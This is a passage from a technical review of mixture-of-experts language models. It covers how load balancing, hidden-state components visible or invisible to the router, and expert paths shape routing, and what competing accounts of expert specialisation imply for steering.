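Models also differ from one another, and the best-tested reason is the amount of text over which training balances the load. Developers train large models on many processors at once, each handling a small batch of text. Common training software computes the balancing term separately for each batch and then averages the results. A batch may contain only a few sequences, often from a single source.

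For example, suppose a model has four experts and sends each token to one of them. It receives two sequences of equal length, one of code and one of prose, and the router confidently splits the code evenly between experts 1 and 2 and the prose evenly between experts 3 and 4. Computed over both sequences together, the earlier balancing term, E × Σ mᵢPᵢ, is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1, the value for perfectly even use. Computed for each sequence alone, it is 4 × 2 × (½ × ½) = 2, so training pushes the router to spread code over all four experts. Routing common tokens by identity avoids most of this pressure, because commas and articles occur in nearly every text, and an expert for commas receives tokens from both code and prose.

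Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demons in the Detail* by training models of 3.4 to 43 billion parameters with both versions of the term. With small-batch balancing, experts received similar shares of English literature, code and maths, and no expert received more than 15 percent of the tokens from any of them. With balancing over the global batch, meaning all the sequences in one training step, many experts received more than 20 percent of the maths tokens. The models also predicted text better.

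A larger batch contains more tokens as well as more varied ones. To separate the two effects, Qiu and colleagues also balanced over a random sample of tokens from the global batch that was only as large as a small batch. On the smallest model, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 8.17 with small batches, 8.04 with the global batch and 8.04 with the random sample. Variety therefore explains nearly all of the gain in prediction. The claim that variety also produces the domain specialists is an inference, because they report this comparison only for performance.

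Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, extended the test to 98 small training configurations. Each model had one layer of 32 experts and learned from Wikipedia articles in eight languages. They measured how specialised each expert was by the share of its tokens that came from its most common language. When they balanced expert use over single sequences, they could have specialised experts or evenly used ones, but not both. Balancing over up to 64 sequences allowed more of both. The choice between four balancing methods mattered much less.

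They also found that experts specialised less when each could take only a limited number of tokens and skipped the rest. OpenMoE had such a limit, which may have contributed to its weak domain specialisation.

However, the languages in this test mostly use different scripts, so an expert for Thai is also an expert for Thai characters, and routing by token identity could produce the same scores. Falke and colleagues also tested larger models, with 9.6 billion parameters, trained on ordinary mixed text, and found that wider balancing improved prediction most on specialised material such as mathematics. They report prediction error and how evenly tokens spread over the experts for these models, but not whether the experts specialised.

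### Why balancing might hide a shared subject

Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical account of the small-batch effect. They write each hidden state in a batch as

hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

where μ is the part that all the tokens share and ξᵢ is what distinguishes token i. The ξᵢ average out to roughly zero. With the router matrix W, every token then receives the same contribution Wμ to its logits. In the toy router from the first section, a shared part of (1, 0, 0) would add 1, 0, 0.5 and −1 to the logits of the four experts, which favours expert 1 for every token.

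Their informal proposition is that a router trained for balance removes this bias by making all the entries of Wμ nearly equal. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the top-k selection nor the gate weights, so the shared direction stops affecting the routing. The proof has three steps:

1. When logits are small, the softmax is approximately linear. Each expert's probability is 1/E plus 1/E times the amount by which its logit exceeds the average logit.
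2. Averaged over the batch, the ξᵢ cancel out, and only the unequal part of Wμ remains.
3. The simplified balancing loss is the squared distance between these average probabilities and 1/E, so it is smallest when the unequal part of Wμ is zero.

If every token in a batch comes from code, then μ may include the information that marks the text as code. Balancing within that batch would push the router to ignore that information. In a global batch, code is only part of the mixture, so what distinguishes it from prose belongs to ξᵢ. Wang and colleagues explain the small-batch result slightly differently, noting that the shared direction changes from one small batch to the next, which may prevent the router from finding the informative directions.

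The proposition assumes small logits and a router trained only for balance. Real routers also train to predict text, so the effect should be only partial. In gpt-oss-20b, the router does respond less to the shared direction in deeper layers. Two models trained without a balancing loss, Trinity Mini and Moonlight, don't show this pattern. But their developers also used a different optimiser (the algorithm that updates a model's parameters), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing.

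### Routing whole sequences

Developers can also rule out token-identity routing by design. In *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) trained small models in which the router chose experts once for a whole sequence, so every token in the sequence used the same experts at a given layer. They compared their main models, which had four experts per layer, with models that routed each token separately.

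Even when the router had to consider the whole text, the experts specialised only weakly by topic. On exam questions from six subjects, some subjects, such as global facts and management, had similar routing patterns. The experts didn't specialise by language either, even in a version trained on Wikipedia in English, French, German and Italian. Sequence-level routing also made predictions worse, with a perplexity of 10.67 against 9.91 for token-level routing on the multilingual data. The models were tiny by current standards, and Fan and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to larger ones.

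### Upcycling, undertraining and the number of experts

Three other explanations are common in the literature but have no direct test behind them.

The first is upcycling. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Mixtral shows little domain specialization because its experts began as copies of one network, which may have limited how far they could diverge. In support, they note that in their own experiments, models trained from scratch eventually outperformed upcycled ones, but this doesn't show how upcycling affects routing. Comparing OLMoE with Mixtral doesn't isolate the effect of upcycling either, because the two models also differ in training data and number of experts. Mixtral's experts also aren't interchangeable, since they divide up parts of speech clearly.

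Wang and colleagues prefer undertraining as the explanation for OpenMoE's token-based routing. DeepSeek-MoE's token-identity routing was already evidence against undertraining as a full explanation. OLMoE is further evidence, because it has stronger vocabulary specialization than Mixtral despite its much longer training. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, a 2026 ICML paper, also complicates the idea that more training makes routing more meaningful. Its measure of semantic specialization doesn't rise steadily during training or keep increasing as models improve.

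The number of experts may matter too. Olson and colleagues suggest that earlier models, with eight to 32 experts, had too few to make fine distinctions. They also report that meaning affects routing more in larger models, with Llama 4 Scout as an exception. But their six models come from three families with different training, so it is hard to attribute the effect to either size or the number of experts. DeepSeek-MoE has 64 small experts per layer and still showed clear token-identity routing, so having many experts doesn't guarantee sensitivity to context.

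### Architecture or training run?

The MoE architecture does not force a router to depend on token identity alone. Attention comes before the experts in each layer, so context can influence even the first selection. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single-layer model can route by task. Its examples include "Paris is in France" and "English is spoken widely in Canada", which belong to different tasks. Both countries follow the token "in", but attention extracts the sentence pattern, and the router uses it to send "in" to a different expert in each sentence.

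The proof shows that suitable parameters exist but does not show that training finds them. In experiments on synthetic data, Nandakumar and colleagues got a much clearer match between tasks and experts when the training objective explicitly rewarded that match than with standard objectives alone.

Fan and colleagues froze the routers of some models at their random starting values and trained everything else. For token-level routing on the multilingual data, perplexity was 9.81, slightly better than the 9.91 of a trained router. When they gave the router new random values at every step, perplexity rose to 11.75. The model apparently needs a stable router but not a trained one, because the other layers can learn hidden states that suit it. Which tokens go to the same expert then depends on the representations the model learns, which is another reason to look at training.

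Token-identity routing is thus mainly a product of particular training runs, except in the first layers, where hidden states are still close to the token's embedding. The strongest evidence is that Qiu and colleagues changed domain specialization by changing only how they computed the balancing term. However, they counted tokens by domain and didn't compare the same word in different contexts, so how far balancing affects token-identity routing remains untested. Premise 1 of the argument about control can therefore be largely true of one model and mostly false of another, or true of a model's first layer and false of its middle layers.

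## What does the router read from the hidden state?

Ye and colleagues split the hidden states of six models into router-visible and router-blind components and tested what information each carries. This is more direct than counting tokens, which can't show what causes a router's choice.

### Splitting the hidden state

If a router has two experts with rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), a token with hidden state h = (3, 1, 2) gets logits of 3 + 1 = 4 and 2. The router's row space is the set of all sums of multiples of its rows, which here means every vector whose first two numbers are equal. The closest such vector to h is (2, 2, 2), the router-visible component. The remainder, (1, −1, 0), is the router-blind component, which adds 1 − 1 = 0 to the first logit and 0 to the second.

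For a real router matrix W, the procedure has three steps:

1. Find perpendicular vectors of length one that span the row space of W, and make them the columns of a matrix V. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, does this.
2. Project the hidden state onto the row space: h_vis = V Vᵀ h.
3. Subtract to get the rest: h_blind = h − h_vis.

The blind component is perpendicular to every row of W. Each logit is the dot product of one row with h, so W h_blind = 0 and W h = W h_vis. Changing the blind component therefore can't change any logit at that layer, whatever the text and however the model was trained.

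The guarantee applies to the vector that enters the router. In the standard design that Wang and colleagues describe, the model normalises the hidden state before routing, which roughly fixes its length. Enlarging the blind component before normalisation therefore shrinks the visible component after it. In a router without biases, this scales all the logits down by the same factor, so the same experts run but with more even gate weights.

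### How many directions can affect the choice?

The row space has at most one dimension per expert. The table shows this limit for Mixtral and the six models that Ye and colleagues studied.

| Model | Size of hidden state | Experts per layer | Maximum visible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4,096 | 8 | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 32 | 1.1% |
| OLMoE | 2,048 | 64 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2,048 | 64 | 3.1% |
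| GLM-4.5-Air | 4,096 | 128 | 3.1% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 1,536 | 62 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 6.3% |

Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that the limit is one lower with a softmax router, because changing every logit by the same amount doesn't affect the routing. In the two-expert example, adding (1, 1, 2) to h raises both logits by 2, so the routing stays the same. At most 7 independent directions can therefore affect the routing in Mixtral, and at most 127 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

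A small share of the hidden state's positions can hold much of the information about which expert will score highest. Ye and colleagues found that router weights tend to be largest on the positions that hold the largest numbers, with an average correlation of about 0.6. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something from part of a model's internal state. Probes given only the 2 percent of positions with the largest average magnitude correctly predicted the highest-scoring expert in roughly 30 to 80 percent of cases, compared with 1 to 6 percent for probes given a random 2 percent.

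Directions in which hidden states vary little affect much of the expert selection. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 directions with the most variation, out of 2,048, the top expert mostly stayed the same, but the expert ranked sixth changed for more than 40 percent of tokens. Ye and colleagues conclude that a few dominant features drive routing, but they tested only the highest-scoring expert, while Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight per token.

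### Predicting this layer's expert and the next one's

Ye and colleagues also trained separate probes on each component to predict the highest-scoring expert at the same layer and at the next layer. The approximate accuracies across the six models were as follows.

| Component given to the probe | Expert at this layer | Expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible | 99% | 35% |
| Router-blind | 67% | 65–75% |

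The probe's 99 percent accuracy on the visible component mainly confirms that the split works, since that component determines the router's choice. The blind component has no effect on this layer's choice, yet a probe can predict the choice from it with 67 percent accuracy. This is possible because the two components vary together. For example, a token from a medical text may carry traces of the subject in both. A probe can therefore show that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

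For the next layer, Ye and colleagues describe 35 percent accuracy as almost no information, although guessing among 32 to 128 evenly used experts would be right only 1 to 3 percent of the time. The blind component also has the advantage of many more dimensions, at least 1,920 in Qwen3-30B-A3B against at most 128 for the visible component. A fairer test would give the probe a random sample of blind directions equal in number to the visible ones, but Ye and colleagues don't report one.

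They interpret this to mean that experts turn information in the blind component into the next layer's routing signal. Work on faster inference suggests that much of this signal exists before the experts run. *DAOP* (2025) applied the next layer's router to the hidden state entering the current layer, in order to start some of the next layer's expert calculations early. In Mixtral, this predicted the next layer's experts with 84 percent accuracy. A similar predictor in *Who Should Own the Expert Cache?* (2026) identified 65 percent of the selected experts, but the figure ranged from 1 to 84 percent across layers. So at some layers the hidden state already contains the signal for the next choice, largely in directions that the current router ignores, while at others the current experts or the next attention step must supply it.

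### The routing signal changes direction

Ye and colleagues measured how each component changes with depth by comparing it between neighbouring layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The blind component mostly scored between 0.75 and 0.90, and the visible component scored much lower. They describe this as a routing signal that rotates from layer to layer.

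The hidden state as a whole changes slowly. In *Communicate the Change*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) measured an average similarity of 0.92 between the inputs to neighbouring expert layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and of 0.73 to 0.95 across eight models. The rotation therefore occurs largely because successive routers depend on different directions of a similar vector. Suppose a token's hidden state stays at (2, 1, 1) over two layers. If the first router's rows use only the first two numbers and the second router's rows use only the third, the visible component turns by 90 degrees, from (2, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1).

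The gap between the components is also partly due to their sizes. If two routers in Qwen3-30B-A3B each used 128 random directions, the visible components of an unchanged hidden state would have a similarity of about 128/2,048, or 0.06, and the blind components about 0.94. Any component that holds 94 percent of the directions of a slowly changing vector would look stable, so stability alone doesn't show that the blind component is a continuous memory stream, which is how Ye and colleagues describe it.

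Successive routers may make different distinctions between tokens, or they may make similar distinctions using different directions. To test this on four models, Labzin and colleagues aligned the visible components across layers as closely as possible using rotations and reflections, which preserve the distances between tokens. They then fitted a single linear rule to predict each layer's visible component from the previous layer's. The rule explained 3 to 22 percent of the variation before alignment and 39 to 71 percent afterwards. After alignment, it explained 79 to 90 percent as much variation as separate rules for each pair of layers.

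Therefore, if one router treats two tokens as similar, the next router tends to do so too. This weakens the suggestion by Ye and colleagues that each layer sorts tokens along a different axis, although much of the variation remains unexplained. Routers are still not interchangeable, and sharing one router's weights between layers made the models much worse.

### Similar hidden states get similar logits

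Wang and colleagues approach the router from the other side, by asking when two tokens must receive similar scores. The simplest version of their answer holds for any linear map:

‖W hᵢ − W hⱼ‖ ≤ ‖W‖ × ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the router matrix can stretch one. Tokens whose hidden states are close together must have logits that are close together. Their Proposition 1 takes into account that hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others:

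‖W hᵢ − W hⱼ‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ × ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The matrix Π keeps only the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and I − Π keeps the others. To prove the bound, we split the difference between the two hidden states into these two parts and apply W to each. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, and W can't stretch the first part by more than a factor of ‖WΠ‖. When hidden states differ little outside the main directions, the last term is close to zero, so similarity in the main directions guarantees similar logits.

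Hidden states that are far apart can also have similar logits. In the first section's toy model, (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 100) are far apart but have identical logits, because they differ only in the blind component. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared all pairs of tokens from 16 web texts at the middle layer of five models. Similar hidden states always had similar logits, but dissimilar ones sometimes did too. In their abstract, they call similarity of hidden states both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but their plots show that it isn't necessary.

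Similar logits don't guarantee the same experts, because two experts may be nearly tied. Labzin and colleagues prove that the selection stays the same if every logit moves by less than half the gap between the lowest selected logit and the highest unselected one. In the toy model these are 1.5 and 1, so changes below 0.25 don't affect the selection. For a token with a gap of 0.01, a tiny change in context could change which experts are selected.

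Proposition 1 does not establish which similarities matter to a trained router. In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) propose an answer based on how training changes the weights. When a token reaches an expert, the basic training update adds a multiple of the token's hidden state to that expert's router row, and further multiples to the expert's input weights. Over time, the row becomes a weighted summary of the tokens the expert has received.

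One experiment replaced the trained router in a one-billion-parameter model with running averages of the hidden states sent to each expert. The model sent each token to the experts whose averages it most resembled. Perplexity was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for a trained router with similar load balancing. Much of a router's job is therefore to measure how closely a token resembles those an expert already handles. That resemblance can be based on any mixture of grammar, meaning and style, so it need not match a category people have named.

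### Why routing patterns are hard to interpret

Wang and colleagues looked for such categories in solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. They ran the solutions through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 percent of expert use. They defined the overlap between two solutions as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 20 experts with 15 in common would have an overlap of 15/25, or 60 percent.

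When different author models solved the same problem, the experts selected for their solutions overlapped by about 60 percent. This was no more than the overlap between one author's solutions to different problems, and well below the overlap between one author's two attempts at the same problem. These results suggest that an author model's writing habits affect routing about as much as the problem does. Each comparison was made within a single MoE model, since an expert in one model has no counterpart in another.

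This result is evidence against the idea that a list of heavily used experts could identify the problem. It is weaker evidence against semantic routing of individual tokens, because all the texts were competition solutions, so even different problems shared much subject matter. Totals over thousands of tokens can also hide differences at the few tokens where the content diverges.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tracked the routing of Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned MoE model, from the prompt into the answer. They used three kinds of paired requests: two concepts explained in the same style, one concept explained in plain or mathematical language, and competition problems to solve in different languages. While the model processed the prompts, the two requests in each pair used nearly identical experts. Once it began to write, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply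 for others, and this difference could not be predicted from the prompt routing. The test is small, but it suggests that prompts alone may be a poor guide to which experts to promote or suppress.

### Are surface features missing from the routing signal?

Another set of probes, by Ye and colleagues, most directly challenges the 2024 findings. They measured how much information each component carries about a token's language, position in the text and identity, using the 100 most common tokens to test identity. In all six models, the blind component carried more of this information than the visible one. The difference was largest in the middle layers, where little of the information was visible to the router, and smaller in the first and last layers, where hidden states are closer to particular input or output tokens. Ye and colleagues conclude that routing in the middle layers bypasses surface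 features and follows a token's semantic function.

The measurements support only part of that conclusion. The difference in size affects these probes too, because a feature spread evenly over the hidden state would be easier to recover from 1,920 dimensions than from 128. A router can also depend entirely on token identity even if the visible component retains little information about it. Suppose a router assigns each of 100 equally common tokens to one of eight fixed groups. Identifying a token takes about 6.6 bits of information, and identifying its group takes 3. If the visible component held only the group, a probe would recover less than half of the information about token identity, even though identity alone determined the routing.

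Routing as a whole does preserve token identity. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a network to guess tokens from the experts that processed them in gpt-oss-20b, one of the six models that Ye and colleagues studied. The network guessed the right token out of about 200,000 in 63 percent of cases when given one token's experts at all 24 layers. A larger network, given the experts for a sequence of 32 tokens, got 91 percent right. The first and last layers may supply much of this information, but Nuriyev and Kulp didn't measure how accuracy depends on the layers used. Semantic routing could also make tokens easy to guess, because few words fit a precise meaning in a given context.

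Even if the visible component held no trace of language, position or identity, it could still encode grammar or a prediction of the next token rather than meaning. Ye and colleagues didn't probe for part of speech, which routing followed in all six models that Antoine and colleagues tested. The case for semantic routing therefore depends on positive evidence, such as Olson and colleagues' finding that two uses of a word share more experts when their senses match.

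There is other evidence that routers respond to more than the token:

- Wang and colleagues shuffled and reversed the tokens of 16 web texts, and routers became less confident in their choices. If routing depended only on identity, a new order would have made no difference to the average.
- Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, predicted the experts in gpt-oss-20b far more accurately from features of the hidden state than from statistics about which tokens each expert receives.
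- *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) compares the experts a Qwen model used just before writing the marker that ends its answer. The routing clearly separated ten different problems, although the predicted token was always the same. The preceding token may have varied, however, so this shows only that the predicted token doesn't settle the routing.

These results are compatible with the strong token and part-of-speech effects in earlier counts. Some of those effects come from the first and last layers. Others can arise even if the router doesn't depend on token identity, just as the blind component predicts which expert is chosen but can't influence the choice. A router that uses context can also send most occurrences of a word to the same few experts if the word rarely changes its role. For the middle layers, the evidence makes routing purely by token identity unlikely. It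 doesn't exclude the Mixtral paper's weaker claim that routing follows syntax, since a word's grammatical role is the kind of broad, context-dependent category that a router could detect.

The probes also do not show what the experts do, because a selected expert receives both components. The visible component is also content, although Ye and colleagues call it control and the blind component content. Ahrac and colleagues showed this in OLMoE by removing the part of each expert's input that lay along that expert's router row, one layer at a time, while keeping the selected experts and their gate weights fixed. In 15 of the 16 layers, this raised prediction loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median increase across 32 other directions taken from the same expert's weights. Editing the visible component can therefore change an expert's output even when the same experts run.

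## Is the meaningful unit an expert, a set of features or a path?

We can know what determines a router's choice without knowing what the chosen expert does or whether promoting it would have a predictable effect. Three research teams reached different conclusions in 2026. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee argue that each expert performs one narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert has many unrelated jobs. Ye and colleagues agree that single experts are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, but find coherent groups of tokens when they follow whole expert paths.

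### One narrow task per expert

Herbst and colleagues began with neurons, the intermediate values that a feed-forward network computes. They tested 58 concepts, such as verbs, LaTeX fractions and function calls in code, in six MoE models and six dense ones. For each concept, they picked the k neurons whose average activity differed most between tokens with and without the concept, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. A classifier using one neuron often did nearly as well as one using 64 in the MoE models, but clearly worse in the dense models. This suggests that dense models spread a concept over many neurons that also serve other concepts.

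The set-up favours the MoE models in two ways. First, the reported score is for the best expert in the best layer, and OLMoE has about a million expert neurons to search, compared with 350,000 neurons in the dense OLMo-7B. Second, each expert's classifier received only tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the router had already partly sorted them. Even if each neuron represented only one concept, an expert wouldn't necessarily be a specialist, because the 1,024 neurons in an OLMoE expert could represent 1,024 unrelated concepts.

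The evidence about whole experts comes from automatic labels. Herbst and colleagues ran two million tokens through three MoE models in snippets of 32 tokens. They ranked each expert's snippets by gate weight times the length of the expert's output vector, which measures how much the expert changes the hidden state. For each expert, a language model read 20 of the top 40 snippets, along with the tokens the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second language model used the label to distinguish ten more of the top snippets from ten that belonged to other experts.

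Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of positive guesses that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found). Expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer, which promotes closing braces inside nested formulas, got a perfect score.

Herbst and colleagues also compared the tokens each expert receives, and the tokens it promotes, with the average for its layer. A score of 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap. The table shows scores for three OLMoE experts, with the vocabulary divided into 5,000 groups of similar tokens.

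| Expert | Role | Tokens received | Tokens promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | Closing LaTeX brackets | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | Rules of role-playing games | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Fragments of Asian and African names | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Expert 59 mostly receives connecting words such as "and", "of" and "into", but promotes words such as "raid" and "spell". Token counts of the kind used in 2024 would have made it look like an expert for function words. This is direct evidence against premise 2 of the argument for limited control, that an expert which receives ordinary tokens does token-level work.

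In late layers, the scores for promoted tokens were much higher with 5,000 groups than with ten. Herbst and colleagues take this as a sign of narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But a finer division raises such scores almost automatically, because merging groups can only hide differences between them.

They then tested whether labelled experts contribute to the output as their labels predict. A language model wrote 20 sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts, based only on the expert's label. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should be active at the last "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among its layer's eight largest contributors to the target word. However, OLMoE selects only eight experts per token, so being in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. The router left the expert out 80 percent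 of the time on sentences written for other experts, but it would leave out an evenly used OLMoE expert for 87.5 percent of tokens anyway.

The labels therefore help predict when the router selects an expert. Herbst and colleagues call the test causal, but it only divides up the contributions in a normal run. They didn't remove or promote any expert to see what would change.

### Many unrelated features per expert

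Lasy and colleagues start from the fact that text contains far more fine-grained patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. They give two reasons to expect that these will be unrelated:

- **Interference.** An expert that handles both injuries and electronic components rarely meets both at once, so the two jobs can share neurons with little confusion. Anatomy and surgery occur together more often and would interfere more.
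- **Load balancing.** The small-batch balancing that Qiu and colleagues studied spreads each subject's tokens over all the experts, so each expert ends up with pieces of many subjects.

OLMoE's full batches held four million tokens, enough to include many subjects, so the second reason applies to OLMoE only if the balancing term was calculated over smaller portions of each batch.

To identify the patterns, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which Olson and colleagues had applied to DeepSeek-R1. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a hidden state from a long list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. As a result, each feature tends to represent one recognisable pattern, such as the names of electronic components.

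For each expert, they took the 20 features that contributed most specifically to its selection. A language model described each feature, and they sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. The 20 features should all fall into one cluster if the expert had a single domain, and into about 50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) = 16.6 clusters if they were random. Each expert's features occupied an average of 11.3 clusters at layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 at the last layer of OLMoE.

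So an expert's features are more varied than a single domain would allow, but more related than a random collection. Expecting a single domain to fit in one cluster is strict, since a subject like medicine could easily fill several of the 50. The count also gives every feature the same weight, so an expert with one main feature and 19 rarely used ones could score as high as an expert that uses all 20 equally.

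Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b illustrates the claim. Its features include words for injuries, code and mathematical notation, the endings of brand names, and components such as diodes and resistors. Some example tokens are pieces of longer words, such as "bruis", "haemat" and "rect" (from "rectifiers"). A role in completing technical words might therefore explain some of these features, but not the code and punctuation.

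### Which descriptions predict routing better?

Lasy and colleagues turned their account into a labelling method, RouterInterp. A language model receives passages for each of an expert's 45 most important features, including some in which the feature is active but the router doesn't select the expert. It then writes a description of the expert, which can have several parts. A second model uses this description to predict which of 100 new passages contain tokens routed to that expert, and 15 of the passages do. The table compares RouterInterp's F1 scores with those for a list of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens and for the method of Herbst and colleagues.

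| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Label from the expert's strongest examples | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The second row can't be compared with the scores above 0.8 in the original paper, because the tests differ. Answering "yes" every time gives an F1 score of 0.67 on a test with ten positive and ten negative examples, but only 0.26 on a test with 15 positives in 100. Herbst and colleagues also tested their labels on the snippets where an expert had its largest effect, while Lasy and colleagues used passages containing any token that the router sent to the expert. For 19 percent of OLMoE experts, the single-task labels were so narrow that they scored zero on this broader test.

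RouterInterp's descriptions are still rough. In one version for gpt-oss-20b, precision was 0.47, so more than half of the passages selected using the descriptions contained no token routed to the expert.

Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral paper's count of how often each expert is chosen for text from different sources, using gpt-oss-20b and about ten million tokens from 16 parts of The Pile. For each expert, they divided a source's share of the expert's tokens by that source's share of all the text. If GitHub supplied 10 percent of the text and 20 percent of an expert's tokens, the ratio would be 2. At an early, a middle and a late layer, most ratios were close to or below 1, though a few experts had much higher ratios for GitHub or arXiv.

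This is evidence against the idea that each expert specialises in a broad subject, and it extends the Mixtral result to a newer model. But the evidence is weakened by averaging over common words, as the original count was, and OLMoE remains an exception.

### Meaning in the path

Ye and colleagues plotted the paths of 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using the highest-scoring expert at each layer. Some colons introduced a data type in Python code, some introduced a list or explanation, and some separated hours from minutes. Although the token was the same, the three uses formed visibly different bundles of paths. Athmaram and colleagues later found that colons in the three uses tended to be routed to different experts at 26 of the 32 layers they examined.

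The example rules out routing by token identity alone, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the colon's function. Type annotations occur in code, and clock times occur in schedules and logs, so the paths might differ because the kinds of text differ. A stricter test would compare all three kinds of colon within the same kind of document.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports a similar result in an experimental model with 8,192 experts. The router selected only a few of the same experts for "bank" in river and finance contexts, and these mostly promoted determiners and other function words. This suggests that the experts handling grammar stayed the same while the others changed with the word's meaning.

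Ye and colleagues next collected the paths that about ten million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens took through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. Tokens with identical paths often had related meanings. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese for blood lipids and the Spanish "grasa" (fat). A third contained brand names, including Adidas and McDonald's.

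With 32 experts in each of nine layers, about 35 trillion paths are possible, so two tokens must be similar in many respects to follow the same path. Ye and colleagues describe thousands of coherent groups, but don't report what fraction of tokens belongs to these groups. Their paths also include only one of the four experts that gpt-oss-20b uses for each token at each layer.

To find the source of these groups, they sorted tokens at each layer into 32 clusters by the router-visible component of their hidden states, then grouped the tokens that shared a cluster at all nine layers. The sequence of clusters only approximates a path. Ten tokens sampled from such a group included 4.3 different vocabulary items on average. The average was 1.4 for groups based on the full hidden state and 1.1 for groups based on the router-blind component, which were almost entirely repetitions of one token.

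An automatic check rated at least 95 percent of the groups of each kind as interpretable, so the router-visible component doesn't produce more interpretable groups. It does bring together different words with a similar use. Ye and colleagues didn't apply the same measure to single experts, so the comparison doesn't show how much following a path improves on looking at single experts.

### Can all three accounts be right?

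The accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the researchers measured different things. Herbst and colleagues describe what an expert does where it has the largest effect, and Lasy and colleagues describe everything that leads to an expert's selection. Ye and colleagues describe what is common to tokens that share a series of expert selections.

Polysemantic experts can easily produce coherent paths. If an expert in one layer handles injuries and diodes, and an expert in the next handles injuries and recipes, a token that visits both is probably about an injury. Paths are therefore coherent partly because each further layer excludes more of the unrelated tokens. Each router and expert works only on the current hidden state, and no component takes the whole path as input, so a path can describe a token well without being a unit that the model uses.

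Herbst and colleagues disagree with Lasy and colleagues about whether one short description can cover an expert. RouterInterp's better scores are evidence for descriptions with several parts, and so are some of the labels that failed in the original study. For example, the label for expert 5 in OLMoE's layer 11 described completing abbreviations, because 11 of the expert's 20 snippets contained "i.e.". The expert also completed "j" to "jungle" and was active in file paths and web addresses.

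These examples all involve continuing a fragment. Lasy and colleagues suggest that experts may group tokens that need the same processing, even if their meanings are unrelated. An expert with a mixture of inputs could then still look like a specialist when judged by its function. They leave this to future work.

The relevant unit could also be smaller than an expert. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranked the neurons in six models by how much they contributed to text from domains such as mathematics, medicine and code, and kept the top 6.25 percent at each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons on average, depending on the model, compared with 15 to 24 percent for samples from different domains and about 6 percent by chance.

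Many of a domain's neurons were in a minority of experts, but those experts also held neurons for other domains. This concentration explained only part of the overlap between two samples from the same domain. The samples still shared 22 to 40 percentage points more neurons than they would have if they had matched only in how many neurons each expert supplied. These results are consistent with experts that do mixed work but receive more tokens from some domains than from others.

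### What each account predicts for steering

If experts are narrow specialists, changing a single expert should be enough to change a specific behaviour. Promoting OLMoE's bracket expert should produce more closing braces, and removing it should leave formulas unfinished, with little effect on other text. But this method would mostly control small operations. The roles that Herbst and colleagues identify are word endings, grammar, subject vocabulary and formatting, not traits like honesty.

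If an expert serves many unrelated features, changing it to alter one behaviour should affect others. Removing expert 2 from gpt-oss-20b to weaken the model's knowledge of electronics might also damage its writing about injuries. Promoting the expert might have different effects in different contexts, since its output depends on the hidden state it receives. An expert could still matter for refusals, but as Lasy and colleagues point out, evidence that it takes part in a behaviour doesn't show that it does nothing else. Anyone who steers with it would therefore need to test unrelated tasks too.

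Zhou and colleagues' results point to another limit. A router can only select whole experts, so it can't switch on the neurons for one domain without making the expert's other neurons available.

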